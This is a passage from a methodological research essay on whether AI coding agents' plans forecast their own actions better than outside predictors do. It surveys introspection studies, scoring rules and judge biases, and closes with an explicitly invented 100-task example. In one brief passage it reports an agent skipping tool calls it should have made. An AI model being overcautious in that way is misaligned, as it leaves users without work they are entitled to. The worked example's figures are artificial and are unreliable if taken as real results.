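The transplanted reasoning came from the same model, and choosing between four moves is much simpler than working in a code repository. A plan is also further from the action than the reasoning just before it, so it may influence the action less. But if a model follows reasoning about the wrong part of the grid, the fact that it follows its own plan is weak evidence that the plan was a good forecast.

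Models can also use another model's reasoning, at least for single answers. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave weaker models the full written reasoning of stronger ones. On competition mathematics, the weaker models came within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger models' accuracy on average. Much of this was copying, since when the weaker models had to answer immediately from part of the reasoning, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the text had stated the answer. A plan item such as "edit line 40 of this file" may work the same way, because any agent can carry it out, even one that would not have thought of it.

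The experimenter can also replace a single item in the plan. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a way to test an agent's reasoning by replacing one step with a contradictory one and rerunning the agent from that point. With a plan, the experimenter could change "search for the function's name" to "list the files in the directory" and leave the rest alone. If the agent then lists the files first, the original item was probably acting as an instruction. If the agent still searches for the name, the item described something it was going to do regardless.

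### Intentions and predictions

Eliciting the plan in a separate branch removes its influence on the agent's steps, but the plan may still be the wrong kind of statement to score as a forecast. Anscombe distinguishes expressing an intention from predicting what will happen. In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the list and the record both say butter but the man buys margarine, the detective's mistake is in the record, whereas the man's mistake is in what he bought, and changing the list wouldn't correct it.

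An agent's plan is usually more like the man's list. Suppose a plan includes "run the tests before submitting" and the agent submits without running them. As a prediction, the plan was wrong. As the expression of an intention, it may have been perfectly sound, and the failure was one of execution. (This way of sorting errors doesn't depend on whether language models have intentions in the full human sense.)

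Such failures are common enough to matter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which models correctly predict an opponent's next move in a game but don't adapt their own play to it. Okcu and colleagues give three examples in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction. In Liu and colleagues' runs without a reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 often wrote its tool calls as plain text, which SWE-agent couldn't execute, and the repeated errors eventually ended 349 runs. A forecast of what the model would try to do in those runs might have been right even though the steps never took place.

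The experimenter should therefore record whether the agent never attempted a step, attempted it and failed, or dropped it because of something it had learned. But all three should count as misses when the plan is compared with an outside predictor's forecast. An agent with an accurate model of itself would forecast its own lapses, and another model could certainly do so if given records of ten earlier runs in which the agent skipped the tests. If the experimenter also reports a more lenient score that gives credit for failed attempts, the outside predictor should get the same credit.

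The wording of the question can affect whether the agent gives advice, an intention or a prediction. "How would you fix this bug?" invites advice about good practice, "What will you do?" invites an intention, and "What will the first ten tool calls in the log of this run be?" asks for a prediction. Anscombe points out that people support intentions with reasons for acting, and predictions with evidence about what will happen. An agent may justify a plan to reproduce the bug by explaining that this confirms the cause. That is a good reason to reproduce it, but poor evidence that an agent that usually skips this step will do it. Since a conversation is easy to copy, the experimenter can ask each question in a separate copy and see whether the answers differ.

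### When to ask

The later an agent is asked for its next step, the less it has left to forecast. In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) forked copies of Qwen3-32B at different points in its reasoning and forced each copy to make its next tool call immediately. On 118 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that require tools, the copies got the exact arguments right only 7.6% of the time at the start of the reasoning, 61.0% after 80% of it, and 97.5% at the end. They named the right tool 98.3% of the time even at the start.

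By the end of its reasoning, a model has often written out the search it is about to run, and any reader could copy it. Asking for the plan late therefore raises every predictor's score and leaves the agent little room for an advantage. If asked early, the agent may know little about its next step that an outsider doesn't. The high score for tool names may only reflect an agent using the same tool most of the time.

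The most useful time to elicit the plan may be partway through the model's reasoning. Okcu and colleagues repeatedly interrupted the reasoning and forced a choice, to see when the model's preferred move stopped changing. In the median case this happened 49% of the way through. In decisions where the text also stated a move, the preference almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Giving a second model the unfinished reasoning from that interval would show whether the move can already be predicted from the text before it is stated.

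An agent can be asked for a plan of the whole run before its first action or after it has read a few files. Before the first action, it has only the task description, so its plan is likely to be generic. After reading some files, it can name functions and tests, and its plan will probably be more accurate. An outside predictor that has read the same files can also be more specific, so a change in the gap between the agent's accuracy and the predictor's is more relevant to self-knowledge than the agent's improvement alone.

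### Whether to allow reasoning

Banning written reasoning during the forecast, as Binder and colleagues do, can create a mismatch between an agent's forecast and its behaviour. Ji and colleagues' added text replaces the model's reasoning with a few stock sentences that end by announcing a tool call, but the actual agent reasons at length before it chooses. A wrong guess may then result from the missing reasoning rather than from the model's inability to predict itself.

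Letting the copy reason brings the forecast closer to how the agent will really choose, but it takes more computation, which matters under Song and colleagues' definition of introspection. The agent and the outside predictor should therefore have the same limit on reasoning. The experimenter should also delete the agent's draft along with the copy, because a draft left in the scored run can steer the agent just as a plan can.

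### Free text or fixed questions

Users read free-text plans, and the model chooses what to mention in them. It can also be vague, with statements like "investigate the issue" that are true of nearly any run. The experimenter can avoid this by asking fixed questions, such as which file the agent will edit first, whether it will run the existing tests before editing, or how likely it is to reproduce the bug. Every forecaster then answers the same questions, and no one has to decide whether "check the fix" counts as running the tests.

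The drawback is that a question can suggest its own answer. Bai and colleagues' method forces the copied model to produce a tool call, even when the agent wasn't going to make one. They examined 11 turns in customer-service tasks where the agent had called no tool. In 9 of them, they judged that the forced copy produced a call the agent should have made. This might help correct an overcautious agent, but all 11 calls were wrong as forecasts. A list of possible next steps therefore needs to include an option for taking none of them.

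Fixed questions also have to stay out of the scored run. An agent that has just read "Will you run the existing tests?" may run them because of the question. Collecting the free-text plan in one copy and the answers to fixed questions in another would keep the questions from shaping the plan.

### Replanning after a surprise

Plans often fail because the world differs from what the agent expected. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of planning when some facts are hidden. In one task, the agent must find a coin in a set of rooms without knowing how the rooms connect. A conservative agent plans only as far as its observations allow and then extends the plan. An aggressive agent guesses the missing connections, plans all the way to the coin, and replans when the environment rejects a move.

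When given statistics about the usual layout, the aggressive agents needed around 40% fewer model calls than the conservative ones, but they treated the statistics almost as facts. If a plan assumes that room 3 lies west of room 8 because it does 83% of the time, and the agent then finds no way west, the plan was wrong about the building but may still have correctly predicted what the agent does when there is a door.

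Adherence measures usually allow for replanning by comparing the agent's actions with the revised plan. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge whether the actions match each planned or replanned step, and a separate judge to decide whether the new plan addresses the reason for replanning. Using the revised plan is reasonable for finding faults in an agent's work but too generous for testing foresight, because an agent that rewrites its plan before every step only has to predict one step at a time.

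When Oota and colleagues' software held agents to a plan written at the start of an ALFWorld task, the agents completed 86% to 93% of the items on average, and the whole plan in 54% to 73% of tasks. When it let them revise the remaining steps after each result, all three models completed 100% of their items. The revised plans were shorter, at about four items instead of six, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Because the agents could change their plans along the way, the perfect score isn't evidence that they could foresee their whole run.

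One solution is to keep the original plan's score and add a new forecast after each surprise. Before the experiment starts, the experimenter defines what counts as a surprise, such as a rejected action or a test that passes when the agent predicted it would fail. At each surprise, the experimenter copies the conversation again and asks the agent in the copy to predict its next few steps, while the scored run continues unchanged. The outside predictor also makes a new forecast then, using the same log.

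The experimenter can also ask for a conditional plan from the start, such as what the agent will do if it can't reproduce the bug, and then score only the branch that occurred. An agent that writes "if the test passes, I will read the documentation" can be right about its own reaction without predicting the test result. An outside predictor can also forecast what the agent will do if the test passes.

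## Choosing the outside predictors and what they are told

An agent's plan may beat an outside predictor only because the predictor is weak. The experimenter can guard against this by using several predictors, which the table lists roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Outside predictor | What it works from | Explanation that a win for the plan rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Most common step | How often each step occurs | The agent mostly repeats one action |
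| Automaton or other frequency model | Which step usually follows which | The plan only lists steps in their routine order |
| Another model without records | The task, instructions and tool list | That model would have expected the same steps |
| The target model, asked about "a capable agent" | The same information as the plan | The target is good at forecasting agents in general |
| Another model shown past trajectories | The task plus logs of the target's earlier runs | The plan describes habits that are visible in those logs |
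| Another model trained on past trajectories | The task plus training on many such logs | The plan describes habits that take many examples to learn |

The plan has to beat the best of these predictors, not just their average.

### Predicting from counts

The simplest predictor always predicts the agent's most common step. Its accuracy can look impressive when an agent uses one tool for nearly everything. An automaton also uses the previous step.

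In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built automata from agents' logs in twelve public datasets covering tasks such as coding, web browsing and customer service. They reduced each message to a label such as "search" or "edit", then recorded which labels followed which. Each automaton has one state per label plus a starting state, for a total of 7 to 43 states depending on the dataset.

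The automaton predicts the next step using counts from past runs, adding one to each count so that no step has a probability of zero. Suppose the logs contain 100 steps that came right after a search, and 60 of them opened a file. With 24 possible labels, the probability of opening a file after a search is (60 + 1) / (100 + 24), or 49%.

Cho and colleagues measured the predictions in bits of cross-entropy, where lower is better. Averaged over five datasets, a predictor based only on how common each label was scored 2.44 bits, which is as much uncertainty as a choice among about 5.4 equally likely steps. The automaton scored 0.93 bits, equivalent to about 1.9 steps, and a statistical model that also used a longer stretch of the log scored 0.73. Some of these predictions were trivial, because many of the logs include the tools' replies and a reply nearly always follows a tool call. A baseline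 for plans should therefore count only predictions of the agent's own actions.

The automaton is also given each real step before it predicts the next one, whereas an agent writes its plan in advance. For a fair comparison, the experimenter can have the automaton generate many whole runs from the starting state and use them to estimate, for example, how often the agent runs the tests before editing. These estimates will be the same for every bug, so if the plan predicts more accurately which file the agent will edit, that may only be because the agent has read the bug report.

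It also matters whose logs go into the automaton. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on three sets of customer-service tasks with the same tools. An automaton built from all four models' logs allowed essentially every step that each model took in new runs. One built from a single model's logs allowed 96% to 99% of another model's steps on average. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the sequence of steps more than the model does. But a step can count as allowed after occurring only twice in the logs, and the models differed in how often they took each step.

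The experimenter should build one automaton from other agents' logs and another from the target agent's own logs. If the plan predicts the target's steps better than the first automaton but not the second, it contains information specific to the target, but counting the target's past steps would reveal that information too.

Very simple predictors can be enough to undermine a claim of introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which models had to report how strongly a fact they knew, such as Paris being the capital of France, competed with a false claim in the prompt, such as Rome being the capital. The correct answers came from the models' activations, so success seemed to require introspection. Singh and colleagues trained a linear classifier that was given only the two names, here "France" and "Rome", as represented before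 the network processes them. It matched or beat the published scores of Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, with 57% against 48% on one of Gemma's measures. The classifier had far more examples than the 30 the models received, but in a related experiment with equal numbers, similar classifiers again did at least as well as the model.

### Asking a model that has never seen the agent work

A language model that has read the task can name particular files and functions, which an automaton can't. Without records of how agents behave, however, it may be worse at predicting the order of steps. On the retail tasks, Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the log of a run so far and asked for the next step. It was right 27.6% of the time. When they added the automaton's probabilities and the most common continuations, its accuracy rose to 65.1%. A longer description of the whole automaton raised it only to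 52.2%, so the layout of the information made a difference of nearly 13 points. (Cho and colleagues chose the best layout on these same tasks, which may flatter it slightly.)

An agent could beat the uninformed version of GPT-4.1 mini by 30 points without any self-knowledge if its instructions described the usual order of steps and the predictor hadn't read them. Part of the improvement may have come from seeing which labels the scoring used.

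The target model can serve as a control if the experimenter asks it "Which steps will you take?" in one copy of the conversation and "Which steps will a capable agent take?" in another. Both forecasts come from the same model with the same information and the same limit on reasoning, so this comparison is fairer than one between different models. Blandfort and Pawar used a question of this kind for their forecasts of how often models behave in certain ways. If the forecast about "you" is more accurate, general skill at predicting agents can't fully explain its accuracy.

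A tie is harder to interpret, because a model asked to imagine a capable agent may imagine what it would do itself, and any private knowledge could then improve both forecasts. Asking about a specific other agent might reduce this problem. A win can also be misleading, because the word "you" may lead the model to use public documentation about itself that it read in training, and an outsider could read the same documentation.

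### Giving the outsider a record of the agent

An outsider without records can fail to predict a habit just because the habit is arbitrary. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and others trained GPT-4o to choose between items such as flats or refrigerators, using random weights for five attributes. The trained model's reports of its weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices, while an untrained GPT-4o's reports correlated with them at only 0.10. Anyone with a log of the trained model's choices could estimate those weights by regression, as Plunkett and colleagues did. The trained model seems to have privileged access when it is compared with the untrained one, which had no such log.

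For agents, the corresponding record is a set of past trajectories. These should come from other tasks, since a predictor that has seen the agent fix the same bug could copy the steps. If the scored runs contain no plan, the past trajectories shouldn't contain one either.

Training an outsider on the logs lets it learn from more examples than would fit in a prompt. Binder and colleagues' cross-trained models are the standard example, and in their experiments the target still predicted itself better than the outsider did. Karvonen and colleagues got a different result when they tested whether models could predict if an edit to the prompt would change a model's response. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other, and each outsider predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself. The self-trained Qwen models came close to Claude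 Opus 4.8 but did not clearly exceed it, although Opus had no training on the targets and saw only the conversation.

The two studies used different questions, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the behaviours Karvonen and colleagues studied arose in ordinary use, so their result is more worrying for anyone hoping to find an advantage in agents. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) still describes privileged access as a matter of debate. It suggests the same remedy for its own experiments, which is to train a different model to predict the target's responses.

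A trained outside predictor can be small. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained "behaviour forecasters" that read one complete run of a reasoning model, including its reasoning and answer. One forecaster estimated how often the model would give the same answer if rerun. Another estimated how much removing each part of the prompt would change the answer. To find the correct values, Levy and colleagues ran the model 10 times on each prompt and, for the second task, 10 times on each shortened prompt.

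The table shows how well each predictor ranked the cases, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. The targets were OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B, both small open models.

| Predictor | OLMo, same answer again | OLMo, effect of removing text | Qwen, same answer again | Qwen, effect of removing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.571 | 0.731 | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.308 | 0.690 | 0.267 | 0.522 |
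| GPT-5.4 | 0.305 | 0.672 | 0.224 | 0.417 |
| OLMo reading its own run | 0.159 | 0.226 | – | – |

The forecasters used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation estimated for Claude and GPT-5.4. OLMo was the worst predictor of its own behaviour, even when it was asked as a follow-up in its own conversation. This is weak evidence about privileged access, because OLMo had no training for the task and is much less capable than the other two readers.

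Each forecaster also began as a copy of its target, so it is not fully an outside predictor. When Levy and colleagues started from random weights instead, the correlations for OLMo fell from 0.723 to 0.534 on removed text and from 0.568 to 0.477 on repeated answers. (These figures come from a slightly different version of the forecaster than the figures in the table.) An experimenter who uses this method as a baseline for plans should start the forecaster from a different model than the target.

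The forecasters did not always generalize to new material. Before further training, forecasters trained on two of the three datasets reached correlations of only 0.005 to 0.242 for repeated answers on the remaining one. Levy and colleagues forecast a model's answers rather than an agent's steps, so it is still unknown how well the method works on tool calls.

### Keeping the comparison equal

The outside predictor needs the same instructions, tool descriptions, step limit and examples as the agent. If the agent sees logs of its earlier runs before it plans, the predictor should see them too, and if the agent has trained on 1,000 of its own runs, the predictor should also be trained on those runs.

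Reasoning is harder to equalise because, even with the same token limit, the agent may have access to reasoning that the outsider never sees. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than an outsider's explanations did. They acknowledge that the model's access to its own reasoning trace may account for some of this advantage, although the Gemma 3 models, which produce no such trace, also showed the advantage. In Levy and colleagues' experiments, removing the reasoning from the forecaster's input cut its correlation on repeated answers from 0.568 to 0.316. If the agent can read its earlier reasoning when it writes the plan, the outsider should be able to read it too.

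An agent can seem to know itself because the outside predictor is less capable. Suppose agent A's plans match 60% of its steps, and model B's forecasts of A match 45%. The 15-point gap may reflect A's self-knowledge, or B may be worse at forecasting any agent. To check, the experimenter can also have B do the tasks while A forecasts B's steps. If B's plans match 47% of its own steps and A's forecasts match 58%, B predicts itself 11 points worse than A predicts B. The average self-prediction advantage across the two agents is then (15 − 11) / 2, or 2 points.

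This calculation assumes that each score is the sum of the predictor's general skill, the target's predictability and a bonus for predicting oneself. Skill and predictability cancel out, leaving the bonus. The assumption is less plausible when scores are near the maximum, because a better predictor can then score only slightly higher than a worse one.

At least one outside predictor should still be more capable than the agent. Ji and colleagues compared small Qwen models with a larger Qwen agent, but those small models are too weak to support a claim about self-knowledge on their own.

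### Predictors from the same family

Similarity between models could still account for the bonus that remains after this correction. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Song, Hu and Mahowald found that being the same model had no effect beyond similarity. Singh and colleagues argue that a model's architecture gives it an advantage in explaining its own activations, because it already works with its own internal representations, while an outsider has to learn to translate them.

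A sibling of the target, such as a different size or an earlier version of the same model, may share many of its habits because the two had similar training. If both search by keyword before reading any files, for example, the sibling could predict that step by describing what it would do itself. Li and colleagues' results with closely related Llama models suggest that a sibling can predict the target's steps as well as the target can on some tasks.

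Mayne and colleagues excluded predictors from the same families as the target and the outside explainer. This keeps shared habits from helping the predictor, but in a test of plans it would also make it easier for the agent's plan to beat the predictor. Including both a sibling model from the agent's family and an unrelated model of similar ability would be more informative. If the plan beats the unrelated model but ties with the sibling, its advantage likely comes from habits the family shares. If the plan beats a sibling at least as capable as the agent, that explanation becomes less likely.

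### Counting the cost of a forecast

An outside predictor that is allowed to run a copy of the agent hardly has to forecast. Karvonen and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem by forbidding their outside predictors to edit the prompt and rerun the target, which would have given them the answer. Song and colleagues' August 2025 definition of introspection addresses the problem by requiring the model to be more reliable than any process a third party could run using no more computation than the model does.

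The third party must have no special knowledge of the situation. Song and colleagues distinguish computational cost from cost in general, so inefficient hardware doesn't count against either side.

Nobody can test every possible process, so a plan that beats every predictor in the table has passed a demanding test but has not been proven to meet Song and colleagues' definition. One predictor that does as well using no more computation than the agent is enough to show that the plan fails to meet it. This definition is more lenient than Binder and colleagues' in one respect. A stronger model that makes the same correct forecast refutes the claim under Binder and colleagues' definition however much computation it uses, but under Song and colleagues' it does so only if it uses no more than the agent.

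Song and colleagues tested models' reports of their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Comşa and Shanahan had asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether the temperature was high or low. They treated an apparently correct answer as "lightweight" introspection, because the temperature had affected the sentence, which had led to the report.

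Song and colleagues repeated this with four models from OpenAI and Google, at temperatures from 0 to 2. They requested a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. They seemed to base their reports on the style requested in the prompt.

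In a further experiment, Song and colleagues asked models to judge the temperature used to generate a sentence. The sentence was one the model had just written, one of its own shown in a separate conversation, or one written by another model. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models did no better on their own sentences than on others'. With accuracy this low, the experiment couldn't have revealed a small advantage. A model may also have no internal trace of its temperature, because temperature takes effect only after the network has computed the probabilities of the next word.

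An experimenter could adapt the "crazy" prompts to check plans, by adding a phrase such as "be very careful" to the task and seeing whether the agent plans extra tests but doesn't run them. If so, the plan probably reflects the wording of the task more than the agent's tendencies.

To apply the definition to plans, the experimenter has to limit how much computation the outsider can use. Suppose a run takes 40 steps and the agent writes 300 tokens at each, while its plan and the reasoning behind it take 1,200. If we ignore the computation used for reading, an outsider with a copy of the agent could run the first four steps with the same 1,200 tokens. Those steps plus a guess at the rest would be a strong baseline to compare with the plan. Bai and colleagues' forked copies, which have to make a tool call immediately, could reveal the first tool with even less computation. A model that uses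 ten times as much computation per token could write only about 120 tokens within the same limit.

The computation used for training is harder to account for. Levy and colleagues' forecasters take very little computation to use, but they needed thousands of labelled examples, each of which required many runs of the target. Song and colleagues' definition leaves unclear whether this computation counts, or whether training on a target's logs gives an outsider "special knowledge". It seems fairest to compare the computation used to make each forecast and report the outsider's training separately, since nobody would count the agent's own training as part of the computation for its plan.

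Running a copy has drawbacks besides the computation it requires. An agent that sends emails or deletes files can't safely do the task twice, and a realistic duplicate of its environment may be hard to build. So a user might prefer an accurate plan even when a copy could make the same forecast with no more computation.

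## Choosing and scoring the steps, with a worked example

The steps worth scoring are those on which competent agents differ, such as whether to reproduce the bug first, how many files to change, or whether to write a new test. Counting steps that every agent takes, such as editing a file before submitting, only brings the scores of the plan and the outside predictor closer together.

### Differences between agents and between runs

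The agents also have to differ consistently. Suppose each of five agents reproduces a certain bug in half of its runs. If two reproduce it today and three don't, they appear to differ, but tomorrow the split may be reversed. Knowing more about any of these agents wouldn't help a forecaster predict whether it will reproduce the bug in a given run.

*The Replay Gap* (2026) measured both kinds of difference in the same way. The experiment repeated the opening actions of a recorded run in a fresh copy of the environment, then either let the same model continue or switched to another. It measured divergence by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of actions into another. This number was divided by length to give a score from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

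On the hardest tasks, when the switch point came early, runs that began with the smaller of two models diverged by 0.634 if the same model continued and by 0.932 if the larger one took over. Runs that began with the larger model diverged by 0.192 if it continued and by 0.910 if the smaller one took over. Switching models therefore added about 0.72 to the divergence for runs that began with the larger model and 0.30 for runs that began with the smaller one. More of the larger model's behaviour stays the same from run to run, so there is more to learn about it.

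*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found similar contrasts after running four models ten times on each of 100 tasks. At the second step, two runs of Claude agreed 74% of the time and two runs of Llama only 27%. Llama's agreement fell to 13% by the third step.

Lowering the temperature to zero, so that a model always picks its most likely next token, doesn't remove this variation. In one case from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning before diverging. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) also advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study.

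Unfortunately, the tasks where agents differ may also be those where each agent is least consistent. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents repeated their own behaviour less reliably on ambiguous tasks than on structured ones, scoring 0.52 against 0.72 on one measure. Ambiguous tasks probably also give agents more room to differ from one another.

### The model-specific share

The model-specific share is the part of an agent's reliable behaviour that other agents' behaviour on the same tasks doesn't explain. Blandfort and Pawar estimate it as

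1 − (r / c)²

To calculate it for one behaviour, such as running the tests before the first edit, the experimenter runs the target agent several times on each task and records how often the behaviour occurs. The experimenter then does the same for a group of other agents and averages their rates. The correlation across tasks between the target's rates and the group's average is r. The ceiling, c, is the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could reach, which is below 1 because a rate from a handful of runs is only an estimate of the agent's true rate.

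Suppose the agent's true rates average 50% and vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (a variance of 0.04). With 10 runs per task, chance adds a variance of about 0.021 to the measured rates. The reliability, or the fraction of the measured variance that reflects real differences between tasks, is 0.04 / 0.061, or 0.66. The ceiling c is the square root of the reliability, 0.81. If r is 0.60, then (r / c)² is 0.55, so the other agents account for 55% of the reliable variation and the remaining 45% is model-specific.

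With only 5 runs per task, the reliability would drop to 0.49. Blandfort and Pawar exclude a model's results on an evaluation when the reliability is below 0.5, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.71, because noise then outweighs signal. Their rule depends only on measured behaviour, so it can't favour one forecaster over another.

A low share is more informative than a high one. If the share is close to 0, as it was on one of Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations (about 0.04), a plan that ties with an outside predictor had little room to do better. A high share shows only that there is something for the model to know about its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar treat the share as an upper bound, because a behaviour can be stable and peculiar to one model even if that model can't report it. They use the share to rank evaluations rather than to measure exactly how much self-knowledge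 is possible.

The share also depends on which other agents are in the group. If the group's own rates are noisy, r will be too low and the share too high. Averaging can also hide a close match, as it can with outside predictors. If only one of five other agents behaves just like the target, the share may look large even though anyone who knew about the similar agent could predict the target well.

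### Finding agents that behave alike

In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find such similar agents without running them. They treat an agent as a model plus its harness, the software that manages its history, planning and reasoning. For their main map, they used the same harness with 100 open models and collected 500 recorded runs of household tasks from ALFWorld, totaling 10,388 steps.

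Each model reads the history up to a recorded step and assigns a probability to the action that came next. The model's coordinates on the map are the logarithms of these probabilities, each minus the model's average log probability. The distance between two models is the square root of the mean squared difference between their coordinates.

Subtracting the average removes differences in overall confidence. Suppose one model gives two recorded actions probabilities of 60% and 10%, and another gives them 30% and 5%. The second model's probabilities are half the first's, so the logarithms differ by the same amount for each action, and the distance after the subtraction is zero. If the second model had given them 10% and 60%, the distance would be large.

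To test whether nearby models act alike, Fujikawa and colleagues also ran all 100 models and compared their actions in four ways. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more similar a model's actions on ALFWorld were to those of its five nearest neighbours than to those of the other models. The neighbours are the closest models on the map, in parameter count, or in measured success rate.

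| Comparison of actions | Map | Size | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each type of action occurs (Jensen–Shannon distance) | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Whole sequence (edit distance) | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Which action follows which (overlap of action pairs) | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| First action (rate of disagreement) | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Models from the same family accounted for only part of the similarity. When Fujikawa and colleagues allowed only neighbours from other families, the figure for whole sequences was still 0.60. In the other three environments, neighbours on the map were mostly about as similar as models with the same success rate.

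In a test of plans, the map could help choose other agents that cover a range of behaviour. It could also identify an unrelated model that acts like the target, which would be an outside predictor that is hard for the plan to beat. The agents should all use the target's harness, because Fujikawa and colleagues found that adding a planning or reasoning step changed a model's position on the map.

The map is less useful for measuring how different two agents are. For eight models, Fujikawa and colleagues compared its distances with a direct measure of how differently the agents' runs were distributed. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but the map's estimates were typically 7.5 times too large. In the behavioural comparison, they ran each model only once per task, so they couldn't compare the differences between models with the variation within each one. The map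 also can't include models available only through services that don't return the probability of a given text, which rules out many commercial models.

### Deciding whether a step matches

Once the experimenter has chosen the steps, the score still depends on what counts as a correct forecast. Suppose a plan predicts that the agent will search for "empty array mean", open stats.py, edit stats.py and run test_stats.py. The agent opens stats.py, searches for "mean of empty array returns", edits stats.py and runs every test in the repository. (To keep the example short, an edit matches if the file is right, whatever the new code.)

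| Matching rule | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole sequence is identical | 0% |
| Same tool and same arguments, in any order | 50% |
| Same tool, multiplied by the overlap of the arguments | 69% |
| Same tools, in the same order | 75% |
| Same tools, in any order | 100% |

The exact match that Ji and colleagues require suits their purpose, because a result fetched in advance is useless if any argument was wrong. For training, they use a more forgiving score:

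score = (1 if the tool is right, otherwise 0) × (average F1 over the arguments in the agent's call)

F1 combines precision, the fraction of predicted words that occur in the real argument, with recall, the fraction of the real argument's words that occur in the prediction. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). All three words of the predicted search occur in the agent's five-word search, so precision is 1, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.75. Opening and editing the file each score 1. The test command scores 0 because its predicted argument shares no words with the real one. The average is 2.75 / 4, or about 69%.

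Some mismatches are only differences in notation. Before comparing repeated runs of clinical agents, *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) sorted the parameters of each database request, because their order doesn't affect the request. Shell commands need similar treatment, because an agent can write the command for the same test run in several ways.

For a plan with several items, the rule also has to specify which item goes with which action. Suppose a plan says "search for something" and then "search for 'mean'", and the agent searches for "mean" and later for "array". Matching the items in order would pair the first item with the search for "mean" and leave the second unmatched. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating agents, avoids this by finding the pairing that matches as many calls as possible. It can require identical arguments, require only that the expected arguments appear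 among the call's arguments, or ignore arguments. The second option suits plans because they usually give less detail than the calls.

Precision is then the fraction of the plan's items that have a match, and recall is the fraction of the agent's calls that do. If a four-item plan matches four of nine calls, its precision is 100%, its recall is 44% and its F1 is 62%. Precision alone would reward an agent for predicting only the obvious steps. *AuditKIT* leaves out any score that would require dividing by zero, which is reasonable for a general toolkit. But in a test of plans, this could let an agent avoid being scored on a hard task by writing a plan with nothing checkable in it, so such a plan should score 0.

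*Agent WARPP* (2025) checks the order of the steps using the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of tools that appears in the same order in both sequences, with gaps allowed. In the example, this subsequence contains three of the four tools, because the agent opened the file before searching. This measure usually suits plans better than requiring an identical sequence, since an extra look at a file shouldn't make an otherwise accurate forecast count as wrong.

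### Using a model as the judge

All of these rules miss a match when the same step is worded differently, so experimenters often use a language model to compare plans with actions. *From Intent to Execution* (2026) gives its judge model the user's request, the predicted steps and the correct steps. The model checks whether the whole plan matches in meaning and order, and how many individual steps match. On one set of tasks, 65% of plans matched as a whole, while the average proportion of matching steps was 80.5%.

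*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that the researchers agreed with their judge in 41 of 50 checks on individual steps and 43 of 50 on final results. Even unbiased mistakes at this rate would make a real difference between forecasters harder to see. If a judge gives the wrong verdict 18% of the time, whoever made the forecast, a forecaster that is right with probability s would score 0.18 + 0.64s, so an 8-point gap between two forecasters would shrink to about 5 points.

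A judge may also favour the agent's own plan because of its wording. The same model writes the plan, the code comments and the reasoning between actions, so it may use the same phrases in all of them. An outside predictor could forecast the same step in different words and get less credit. This is a risk rather than a measured effect, but it would look just like self-knowledge in the results.

To reduce the risk, the experimenter can have another model rewrite every forecast in the same format, then show the judge only the tool calls. The judge should also come from a different model family than the agent and the outside predictor. Blandfort and Pawar took a similar precaution when they graded behaviour. Their usual grader was a Gemini model, so they used a GPT model to grade Gemini's responses.

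The worked example avoids most of these problems by using yes-or-no questions that a program can answer from the log.

### An invented test with 100 tasks

All the figures in this example are invented. A coding agent works on 100 bug reports without a plan in its context. For each one, the experimenter asks five questions:

- Will the agent run the existing tests before its first edit?
- Will it reproduce the bug?
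- Will it change more than one file?
- Will it write a new test?
- Will it search by keyword before opening a file?

In a separate branch, the agent writes a plan and then answers the five questions. Model B, a different model of similar ability, answers them from the same task description, instructions and tool list. In another condition, B also reads 20 of the agent's past trajectories from other tasks. The simplest baseline answers each question with the most common answer to it in the agent's past runs.

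Five other agents also do the tasks with the same harness. They split 3–2 on 150 of the 500 questions, and at least four of them agree on the other 350.

| Forecaster | All 500 questions | 150 split questions | Other 350 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 320 (64%) | – | – |
| Agent's plan | 355 (71%) | 84 (56%) | 271 (77%) |
| B without records | 350 (70%) | 72 (48%) | 278 (79%) |
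| B with 20 trajectories | 375 (75%) | 90 (60%) | 285 (81%) |

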